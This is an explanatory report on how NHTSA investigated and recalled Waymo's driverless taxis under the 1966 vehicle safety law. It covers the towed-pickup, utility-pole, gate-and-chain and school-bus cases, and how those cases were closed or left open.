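# NHTSA's investigations and recalls of Waymo driverless vehicles

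## How does NHTSA investigate and recall a car that has no human driver?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, investigates safety defects in motor vehicles and oversees recalls. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. It owns the cars and makes the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving. Since early 2024, NHTSA has dealt with Waymo cars that hit a towed pickup truck, ran into gates and chains, passed stopped school buses, struck a child and entered closed roads. It has done so under a statute that Congress wrote in 1966 for cars with human drivers.

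### What counts as a safety defect

That statute, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, gives NHTSA grounds for a recall if a vehicle fails to meet a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. Federal standards cover matters such as brakes, but NHTSA does not yet have one for how an automated system must drive. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would ask for public comment on ways to test an ADS's "behavioral competencies". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal work on such requirements as still under way in July 2026. For now, a case against a driverless car's driving depends on showing a safety-related defect.

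The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 30102* defines "defect" rather circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. It defines "motor vehicle safety" as performance that protects the public against an unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens. A defect leads to a recall only if it relates to safety in this sense, which excludes flaws such as poor seat upholstery.

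Courts have clarified what counts as a defect and an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA (2016) collected their rulings in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" means little more than "not trivial". The performance record can be enough to show a defect, so NHTSA does not have to find the engineering cause. Two years later, in a case about carburetors that could set an engine on fire, the same court held that when a hazard is serious, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable, so NHTSA does not have to wait for someone to be hurt.

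In the same bulletin, NHTSA said that software is motor vehicle equipment and that its authority extends to fully self-driving vehicles. It added that once the root cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists even if nothing has failed on the road. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, and the cases it relies on concern conventional parts. Their reasoning is somewhat harder to apply to driving, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on the situation. A cracked wheel is always a failure, but crossing a center line may be a serious error on one street and the right way around an obstacle on another.

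States and cities write traffic laws, and their police enforce them, ordinarily by ticketing the driver. NHTSA assesses whether the vehicle, as a product, poses an unreasonable risk. A car that stops briefly in a bus lane may break a local rule without endangering anyone, and a car can have a safety defect even if it obeys every rule. But many traffic laws exist to prevent the crashes that concern NHTSA, so the agency treats a violation as evidence of a possible defect, without having to prove the violation as a court would.

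### From complaint to recall query

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the usual process. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) starts with public complaints, which number more than 6,000 a month, and with manufacturers' data, news reports and other sources. Staff then rank a suspected problem by severity and frequency on a grid. In the generic version of that grid, severity depends partly on whether a typical driver or occupant would notice something wrong, such as a warning light or an abnormal noise. This criterion makes less sense for a driverless taxi, because a passenger may well notice the danger but isn't driving.

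If the evidence is strong enough, ODI opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. It publishes a summary of the issue, sends the manufacturer a letter demanding information, and studies the reply. ODI can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. At that stage it may send further letters, question other manufacturers for comparison, and order tests or inspections. If the evidence points to a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall.

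Ordering a recall is the last step. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30118. Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the government must first announce an initial decision that a defect exists and give the manufacturer and the public a chance to present arguments. If it still finds a defect in its final decision, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. The U.S. Code's *§ 30120. Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires the remedy to be free of charge.

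NHTSA says it oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 and needed only 88 formal investigations, largely because manufacturers had agreed to act after informal discussions. When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle at NHTSA's urging during or after an investigation, the agency calls it an "influenced recall", though the procedure from then on is the same as for any other recall.

ODI can also investigate a recall. In this type of investigation, called a recall query, it examines whether the manufacturer notified owners properly and whether it provided an adequate remedy within a reasonable time.

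### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Complaints from vehicle owners are of little use when the owner is also the manufacturer. The Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021 and has since amended three times, fills part of this gap by requiring crash reports. NHTSA issued the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) in April 2025. It took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs for three years from its issue date, and NHTSA was still publishing crash data under it in June 2026. NHTSA has also planned to make the reporting requirement permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

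The order applies when the ADS was in use at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. Waymo has five days to report a crash on a public road if:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Waymo must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that figure, it must report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, if a human driver bumps into the back of a waiting Waymo car, causing $500 of damage and no injuries, the crash need not appear in the data.

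Waymo must also report crashes to which its car merely contributed, for instance by braking. The duty begins when the company hears an allegation from any source, before anyone has verified it. Waymo can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of what happened. Those are probably the three most useful entries for working out why a crash occurred.

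The larger limitation is the definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact and at least an allegation of damage, injury or death. A car that runs a red light, drives toward oncoming traffic or passes a school bus with its stop arm out triggers no report if it hits nothing. NHTSA reserved the right to consider and investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them some other way. Of the 31 incidents it listed in its first letter to Waymo in May 2024, 20 came from reports under the order. The other 11 came from posts on Reddit, X, YouTube and Instagram, so NHTSA depended a good deal on bystanders to record violations that didn't involve a crash.

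### What NHTSA asks when the driver is a product

During an investigation, NHTSA sends letters called information requests. In a case about a conventional car, it asks how often a part failed, in which vehicles, and what the manufacturer knew. The police, an insurer or a court usually decides whether the driver should have braked sooner. In its letters to Waymo, NHTSA kept the standard questions about complaints, lawsuits and damage claims, and added many about how the vehicles drove.

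NHTSA sent Waymo the first information request, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), on May 23, 2024, after reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. For each crash, NHTSA asked for all video from 30 seconds before contact until the event ended. For incidents that were not reportable crashes, it asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. Waymo had to synchronize the video with a rendering of the automated driving system's planned path, its predictions of other road users' movements, and the speeds involved. NHTSA also asked for a brief explanation of the system's decision-making, and for further views of its perception and planning wherever the video did not make its behavior clear.

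These records let an investigator distinguish between errors that look the same from outside the car, whereas a human driver could only recall what happened. A car may hit a chain because its sensors missed it, because the software classified it as harmless, or because the planning software produced a bad path around it. Each error would need a different repair.

In the letter, NHTSA also came close to stating a standard for judging the vehicles. It was concerned about collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That phrase is not in the statutory definition of a defect, and it compares the vehicle with a human driver, whereas the court cases compared one part with similar parts.

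The second letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), followed on June 11 and covered the whole fleet. Waymo had to report miles driven and the number of incidents by month and area from July 2021 through June 2024, with separate figures for cars with and without a human supervisor on board. With these figures, NHTSA could calculate incident rates, which crash reports alone do not allow, and see whether having a supervisor made a difference.

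In this letter NHTSA expressly included driving "likely in violation of traffic safety laws" among the behaviors under investigation, whether or not the police had issued a citation. It also defined the system under investigation to include equipment and data "on or off the vehicle". This definition is relevant to remote assistance, in which Waymo staff respond to a car's queries or give it guidance from a distance. NHTSA had already asked in May for video of any remote assistance in the listed incidents, and it now asked how Waymo designs and changes the interface those staff use. It also asked for a history of relevant design changes since March 2020 and any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days.

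NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3 and prompted by a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus, focused more on traffic law than earlier requests had. NHTSA asked what criteria the ADS or remote assistance used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus. It also asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with each applicable traffic safety law, and on what basis. NHTSA requested the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate, and the time at which a car without a supervisor had requested remote help. Waymo's answer would describe a policy that applies across a fleet, rather than one driver's decision on one occasion.

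Waymo faces civil penalties if it does not answer NHTSA's questions promptly and fully, whether or not the cars turn out to have a defect. In both 2024 letters, the maximum was $27,168 per violation per day, up to $135,828,178 for a related series of daily violations. By December 2025, the figures were $27,874 and $139,356,994. A single violation would take almost 5,000 days, or more than 13 years, to reach the overall maximum. Waymo can claim confidentiality for business information in its replies, so the public may see all of NHTSA's questions but only part of the answers.

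### The first recall: software that Waymo had already replaced

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came before any of these letters and shows how the procedure works when the manufacturer owns the fleet. Waymo described the defect, its history and the remedy in a public filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

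The ADS had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the tow truck and the pickup behind it. Waymo did not describe any traffic violation by its own cars, and by its account the tow truck was driving improperly, going straight in a shared turn lane. The error was still a performance defect because the software could repeat it when it encountered the same arrangement of vehicles, as it had just done in the second car.

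Waymo recalled its fifth-generation ADS with any software older than the driverless release of December 20, 2023. It entered "N/A" for the part number on the recall form. The recall covered 444 systems, an estimated 100% of which were defective. A bad batch of bolts may affect only some of the cars recalled, but every car with the old software had the same flaw. The cars needed no new hardware, so repaired systems differed from recalled ones only in their software version.

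Waymo installed the new software between December 20 and January 12, so all the affected vehicles had been updated by the time it filed the recall report on February 13. Normally a manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of its report, but federal law does not require owners to bring their cars in, and some ignore the letter. Waymo owned all the affected vehicles and had never offered one for sale, so it could update them itself, and it stated that no notice to owners or dealers was necessary. It is still uncertain whether the new software works. The filing gives little information about this, since it does not state the cause of the defect and describes the remedy only as part of a new release.

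Waymo called the recall voluntary, and its chronology lists five discussions with NHTSA between December 15 and February 7 but no formal investigation or order. The word is legally misleading, though, because § 30118 of the U.S. Code requires a manufacturer to notify the government when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety. NHTSA sets the deadline at five working days after the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the safety defect. Waymo could use its judgment about whether the towing problem was such a defect, but once it decided that it was, it had to report it. Waymo wrote in the filing that it was submitting the report "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

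Whether Waymo reported on time is arguable. Its Safety Board made its decision on February 7, and the report followed four working days later, within the deadline. Yet the company had understood the problem well enough to start installing a fix on December 20, seven weeks before that decision. Waymo explained that further analysis had confirmed the low severity of the collisions and the extreme rarity of the situation. It also said it had "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA", which it did not specify. NHTSA can open an investigation, known as a timeliness query, when it suspects that a manufacturer reported too late. In its acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo to identify the component and explain how it had determined which systems were affected, but did not complain about the timing.

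## What did the investigation of May 2024 find, and why was it closed?

NHTSA opened its first formal investigation of Waymo on May 13, 2024, three months after the recall over the towed pickup. The preliminary evaluation, PE24016, concerned what the agency called "unexpected ADS behavior". In its opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), NHTSA counted 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and knew of no injuries. It estimated that 444 vehicles had the fifth-generation system, the number Waymo had given in its February recall. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened at least four investigations in a month into vehicles that do some or all of their own driving, and that the agency appeared to be regulating them more aggressively.

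### From 22 incidents to 31

In each of the 17 crashes, the Waymo car was the only vehicle being driven, and it hit a stationary or nearly stationary object, such as a gate, chain or parked vehicle. NHTSA also counted cases in which a test driver was on board and the ADS disengaged moments before the incident.

The other five incidents were possible traffic violations, such as driving in an opposing lane with oncoming traffic nearby or entering a construction zone. NHTSA investigated these together with the collisions. It noted that some of the collisions came shortly after the car had behaved unexpectedly near a traffic control device, and it wanted to know what the incidents had in common. For example, a car that mistakes a barrier for open road may break a traffic rule and then hit something a few seconds later.

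Ten days after opening the case, NHTSA had found nine more incidents. It listed all 31 in its first letter to Waymo, which identifies most of the crashes only by report number and describes the rest in a line each. They can be grouped as follows:

| What happened | Incidents | Where NHTSA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a gate, chain, parked vehicle or other object | 20 | Waymo's crash reports |
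| Collision with a utility pole | 1 | YouTube |
| Driving in an opposing lane | 2 | Reddit and X |
| Driving through road works, or blocking a road or stopping among cones at a detour | 2 | X and Reddit |
| Driving in a San Francisco transit lane | 1 | YouTube |
| Repeatedly leaving the lane while following a towed tree | 1 | Instagram |
| Other behavior at a stop sign, at an intersection, after a left turn and in a parking lot | 4 | YouTube, Reddit and X |

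Waymo later counted seven collisions with gates or chains among the listed incidents, the earliest in December 2022. That leaves about 13 crash reports involving parked vehicles and other objects. The public posts are weaker evidence than the crash reports, because a bystander's video can show where a car went but not why. NHTSA described one post only as "alleged problematic behavior".

On the day the investigation opened, a passerby in Phoenix filmed a Waymo car responding incorrectly to a towed tree. Four months earlier, Waymo had finished installing software meant to handle a badly towed pickup. The two errors may have had different causes, but in both cases the car was reacting to a large object that does not normally move along a road. In its second letter, NHTSA asked how the system handles such objects.

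NHTSA said that several of the 31 incidents, not all of them, involved clearly visible objects that a "competent driver" would avoid, and that a number of the incidents had happened near pedestrians or other road users. The remark about visible objects helps explain why NHTSA investigated crashes that had hurt nobody. Hitting a chain across a driveway does little harm to a car or its passengers, but a car that drives into a chain in plain view may have a fault that would be much more dangerous with something else in its path.

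### The utility pole recall

The last item on NHTSA's list was a crash from two days earlier, on May 21, 2024. An empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix began to pull over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. The crash caused some damage to the car and left a minor dent in the pole. NHTSA had a video of the aftermath but did not yet have a crash report number.

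Waymo filed a recall on June 10. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it wrote that a collision with a pole, or a similar permanent object, could occur only if four conditions held at once:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no "hard road edge" between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
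3. The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be when the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not define its terms. A hard road edge seems to be a line on the map that the car treats as a physical limit, like a curb. The damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do, so that a car can drive over a plastic bag but not a brick.

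On an ordinary street, poles stand behind the curb, so the first condition isn't met and a wrong damage score makes no difference. The Phoenix alley had no curb, and the poles stood on the same surface the cars drove on. A car driving straight down the middle would still have missed them, but the Waymo car had to move to the side to pick up its passenger, and there was no trash can or parked car beside the pole to keep it away.

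All four conditions were necessary, so removing any one of them would have prevented the crash. Waymo removed the first by adding hard road edges around poles to its map, and it also changed the software to improve the car's response to poles. It started producing map updates on the day of the crash, installed the new software in every affected car between May 29 and June 3, and had every car using the new map by June 6. The software change is more general, because the map can protect a car only from poles marked on it.

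Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 5 to report the old combination of software and map, and the company filed the report three working days later. A single low-speed crash had led to the recall, which covered 672 systems, all of them defective by Waymo's estimate. That was about 50% more than the 444 in NHTSA's opening summary less than a month before, so the agency's figure was probably already out of date.

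Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", as the cause of the defect. The four conditions describe when the crash could happen, but they do not explain why a perception system would score a utility pole as nearly harmless. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, asked on his blog, Safe Autonomy, how such a score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing and been discovered only after a crash. The recall covers software and maps going back to March 17, 2022. Waymo did not say when the fault first appeared, but it may have been present for more than two years before the crash.

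Koopman thought the car had correctly identified the pole as a utility pole, but that a setting somewhere in the software marked utility poles as acceptable to hit. The error would then have applied to every utility pole. He acknowledged that the details were speculation and that there were other possibilities. Waymo wrote only that the system had assigned a low score to "the object". That fits Koopman's explanation, but it also fits a less alarming one, in which the system misjudged this particular pole, or poles seen from certain angles.

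The two accounts also differ over the map. Koopman argued that there was no mapping error, because the alley was drivable from side to side apart from the poles, and that changing the map was only a workaround. Waymo wrote that the updates would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the old map had not met the company's own rules. If so, two safeguards failed at once in the alley. Koopman's argument that the map was not the root of the problem is stronger, since a car that recognizes a pole as dangerous should not need a line on a map to avoid it.

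More broadly, he argued that developers have to validate every mode of operation, including unusual ones. He suspected that the car could drive along the alley without trouble and failed only because it was pulling over. Taxis pull over routinely, at the start and end of every ride. Fewer of Waymo's tests may have involved alleys with poles in the roadway, but its cars were already picking up passengers in one.

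### The gate and chain recall

The investigation's second recall took far longer than the first. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) on May 12, 2025, a day short of a year after NHTSA opened the case. The recall covered 1,212 systems with software released before November 7, 2024, and concerned collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers".

Waymo counted 16 such collisions. They included the seven on NHTSA's list, which happened between December 4, 2022 and April 25, 2024. During the investigation, Waymo told NHTSA about nine more, which happened between February 28 and December 11, 2024. The earliest of those nine happened almost three months before NHTSA's letter but was not on its list. None of the 16 caused an injury.

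Waymo says that it had identified these barriers as "an area for improvement" through its own safety processes before NHTSA stepped in, and that software changes were already under way. It kept improving the software through 2024, up to the November 7 release, which every car had by December 26. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until May 1, 2025, more than four months after the last car received the fix. In the pole case, the board decided one day before the last cars received the new map.

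Waymo's only explanation for the interval is that it had "ongoing discussions" with NHTSA about how to compare the risk of autonomous vehicles with other risks. This suggests that the two sides disagreed, or at least were unsure, about whether the collisions amounted to a safety defect. Waymo could have pointed out that nobody had been hurt in two years. NHTSA could have replied that courts do not require it to wait for an injury, and that 16 similar failures are hard to dismiss as trivial. The filing does not record what either side argued.

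Waymo filed the recall on May 12, seven working days after the board's decision, but NHTSA allows only five. The delay did not affect anyone on the road, because the cars had been running the new software since December. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported Waymo's assurance that the update had resolved the underlying issue and that the recall did not affect current operations.

In the recall report, Waymo wrote more cautiously that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last of the 16 happened on December 11, when only some cars had the new version, and Waymo did not state which version that car was running. If it was the old one, the crash reflects only the slow rollout, which took seven weeks, compared with six days for the pole software. If it was the new one, the remedy had already failed once.

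The report gives even less information about the cause than the one on the pole. The field for the cause again contains "NR". In the defect description, Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", which covers almost every possible error. NHTSA had asked for video and planning data that could distinguish such errors, so it may know which ones occurred. The public cannot tell from the filing whether Waymo fixed one fault or several, or whether the cars might still mishandle a different kind of barrier.

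### The closure and its numbers

NHTSA closed the investigation on July 25, 2025, after 14 months. It took no further action and never upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The agency cited its analysis of the available data and Waymo's two recalls, according to *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025). *Feds End Probe Into Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (Chiem, 2025) mentions software updates as well as the recalls. Waymo said it was pleased with the outcome. By then it had more than 1,500 vehicles on the road and was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week.

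The investigation began with 22 incidents, but NHTSA eventually identified 367, including 109 crashes and one injury (Asianet Newsable, 2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on the CarComplaints website, gives the same numbers but calls the 367 "reports". Several people can report one incident, so 367 reports could mean fewer than 367 incidents.

The 367 are most likely separate incidents. NHTSA's standard form for opening and closing a case has rows for "all incidents", crashes and injuries, in that order, and the three published figures match those rows. When NHTSA closed a similar case against Zoox, another robotaxi company, it removed duplicates from the total. The increase from 31 probably reflects Waymo's answers to the second letter, in which NHTSA asked about three years of driving. Besides traffic violations, NHTSA asked about incidents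 such as unauthorized driving on private property and overreactions to signs or signals.

On this reading, 258 of the 367 incidents (70%) involved no crash. When the case opened, most of the incidents were crashes (17 of 22). NHTSA had started mainly with collisions because companies have to report them. Once it could demand Waymo's own records, it found that violations and other odd behavior were more common.

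Many of the 109 crashes may have been very minor contacts, which companies had to report until an amendment to the Standing General Order took effect in 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside on the way into a parking lot. Judging how often the cars crashed also requires knowing how many miles they drove in the same period, and the press accounts of the closure don't give a crash rate per mile.

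Still, the recall reports cover only a small part of the 109 crashes. Waymo described one collision in the pole report and 16 in the gate report. Even if all 17 are among the 109, at least 92 crashes were of some other kind or went unmentioned. The one injury must also have happened in a different crash, since Waymo stated that nobody was hurt in those 17.

### What the closure left open

When NHTSA closes a case without further action, it stops investigating for the time being. It does not certify that the vehicle is safe, and the statute does not require it to make such a finding. NHTSA had opened a case on Zoox three days before the Waymo one, and its closing summary for that case, *ODI Resume* (2025), reserves the right to take additional action "if warranted by new circumstances". Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* quotes the same words from the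 closure of a case against General Motors' robotaxi company.

NHTSA had stronger grounds for closing its Zoox investigation than its Waymo one. It had been investigating sudden braking that led to rear-end collisions. Zoox recalled its software for braking unnecessarily hard, then gave NHTSA data showing that the update had resolved the problem. That recall dealt with the main behavior under investigation, while Waymo's two recalls dealt with poles and barriers, which were only part of a much wider case.

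According to Shepardson, NHTSA closed the investigation partly because of two recalls, in each of which Waymo had declared a defect in its entire driverless fleet. The law firm Husch Blackwell told clients in *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) that the agency had closed the case after "finding no systemic safety violations", but the reasons Shepardson reported include no such finding. The firm supported its claim with 14-month-old figures from the opening of the investigation, which listed 22 incidents and no injuries.

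Neither recall covered collisions with parked vehicles, although NHTSA had named them in its opening summary. The recalls also did not cover driving in opposing lanes, entering construction zones, or disobeying signs and signals. NHTSA may have decided that these incidents were too rare or too mild to show an unreasonable risk, or Waymo may have changed the relevant software without declaring a defect. Driving in opposing lanes is particularly hard to assess because an investigator would have to separate the reasonable maneuvers from the dangerous ones. The accounts of the closure do not show how NHTSA dealt with each type of incident.

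In June 2026, after the investigation had closed, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. These recalls show that closing the investigation had not settled how the cars behave around road works, but they do not prove that the 2024 fault had persisted, since freeway driving makes different demands from city driving.

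On October 17, 2025, twelve weeks after closing the investigation, NHTSA opened a new preliminary evaluation of the same fifth-generation Waymo system because one of the cars had driven around a stopped school bus while students were getting off.

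## Why did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, and did the recall stop it?

An incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, prompted the new case, PE25013. A school bus had stopped to let students off. Its red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out on the left side, and a crossing control arm extended from the front to keep children from walking too close to the bumper. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that a Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. The car then swung right to avoid the corner of the bus and turned left across the front, passing the crossing arm near the students. It continued down the road past the bus's entire left side, including the stop arm.

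Waymo told the Austin television station KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. KXAN's report appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A stop arm on the left of a bus may well be hidden from a car on the right. But the crossing arm was at the front, where the car had to drive around it, and NHTSA did not mention any visibility problem in its summary.

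When NHTSA opened the case on October 17, it knew of only this one incident, from a media report, and of no crash or injury. But it judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high", citing its discussions with Waymo and the miles driven by the ADS, which had passed 100 million in July and were growing by about two million a week. NHTSA did not spell out its reasoning, but presumably it was that the cars share software, so any of them could repeat one car's mistake. A fleet driving that much would meet many stopped buses, and the failure that was filmed was probably not the only one. This reasoning doesn't show how often the cars failed, but its conclusion was correct, as cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had already recorded several more incidents.

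### The fault Waymo reported

Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on December 10. It designs the ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is sensible when a city bus is trying to get through a narrow street, but at a stopped school bus it could go wrong in three steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
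2. The ADS determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature itself was older, but according to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the driverless software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. Waymo did not say how the new predictions were wrong. The software may have mistaken a bus loading children for one about to pull away, in which case a car waiting in front of the bus would seem to be blocking it.

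With the remedy, staying still for a school bus with active signals now takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo did not say whether it had also corrected the predictions. It said the new software contained "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses but did not specify what they were.

Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but it may have involved a different bus. Waymo says it found its case through its own monitoring and that the car slowed, while NHTSA says the car in Atlanta stopped. The recall report does not mention Atlanta. If the signals there really were hidden from the car, that was a different problem from the one the recall addressed.

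In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause of the fault and wrote a fix. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car received it between November 5 and 17. On December 2, after reviewing data on how often human drivers pass school buses, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. It covered 3,067 systems, compared with NHTSA's October estimate of 2,000. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 had the defect, and all had already been updated.

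The recall's submission date is six working days after the board's decision, one more than NHTSA allows. However, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the recall to the Monday of that week, which would have met the deadline. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations for incidents between September 25 and November 14. It conceded that driving past a stopped school bus may be riskier than waiting, but pointed out that its pedestrian-detection sensors kept working throughout.

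### Austin's 19 violations

Cameras on Austin Independent School District buses film passing vehicles, and the district mails a citation to the registered owner. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. Staff found the violations only after the Atlanta incident led them to review their footage, the district's assistant police chief explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. On October 29, with 12 violations on record, the district asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. Waymo replied on November 5, the day it began releasing the hotfix, that it had made "certain software updates".

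Austin ISD's next letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), dated November 20, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

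Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of November 5 but before it finished rolling out the software update on November 17. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places all 19 between August 19 and November 14. Some or all of the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but these five violations don't show whether the completed fix worked.

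On November 24, ODI's director, Tanya Topka, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), citing the district's letter. She asked whether Waymo had stopped running at the requested times or planned to, whether it had developed an appropriate software fix, and, if so, whether it would file a recall. The Safety Board's decision came eight days later. Waymo called the recall voluntary, as it had the one in February 2024, but this time Topka had asked about a recall first.

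Waymo refused to suspend service. It said it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's police said Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment".

Waymo had some grounds for disagreeing. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo told KXAN that its cars had gone ahead cautiously, with nobody in their path. Children were visible in six of the Austin videos that KXAN reviewed. Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. A survey-based estimate in Education Week (2026) puts the number of violations at 42 million a year nationwide, and the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. Waymo's 19 are less than 0.3% of that total, but without knowing how many stopped buses each encountered, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars passed them more or less often than human drivers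 did.

Under the district's request, Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service every school day. Waymo had already installed the hotfix on every car when the district sent the request, so the remaining dispute was whether to trust the new software before it had a track record.

### Violations outside Waymo's explanation

Atlanta's school district had its own record of violations, which does not match the recall report well. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six cases since May 2025, the latest on November 11. Waymo attributes the violations to software it first released on August 20. The newspaper does not date each case, but a count that starts in May implies at least one violation before that release. Austin's footage begins on August 19, a day before the release and about four weeks before most cars had the software, so a few of its violations may also have happened without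 it.

The Austin and Atlanta districts recorded 25 violations up to November 14. Austin's system sends out citations for the violations it films, and Atlanta's police mailed Waymo six notices with a $1,000 fine each. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault. The other 13 violations either had a different cause or Waymo had not connected them to the fault when it filed.

The Atlanta videos hint at another possible cause. In at least three of them, the Waymo car crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus. The car was presumably behind the bus and not blocking it, so the recall report does not explain the maneuver unless another priority vehicle was nearby. It looks more like how a car passes a broken-down truck. In the other Atlanta cases, the car slowed or stopped briefly and then continued, which fits Waymo's account much better.

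Waymo's recall report suggests that the problem began before the August release. Engineers found the fault while analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with their stop arms out, which implies that some cars had already been doing so. The August release probably made the problem worse. But Waymo declared a defect only in software released from August 20 until the hotfix, so it did not acknowledge any earlier fault in the recall.

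### After the fix

In Austin the violations continued after November 17, though probably less often. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that the district had counted 20 citations by December 1. Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that at least three Austin violations followed the update. Atlanta's schools were no longer relying on the software and had told bus drivers to make sure that any Waymo car had stopped completely before they opened the doors.

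In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation head, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that there were "another two or three violations" afterward. According to Education Week, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane on December 19 as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

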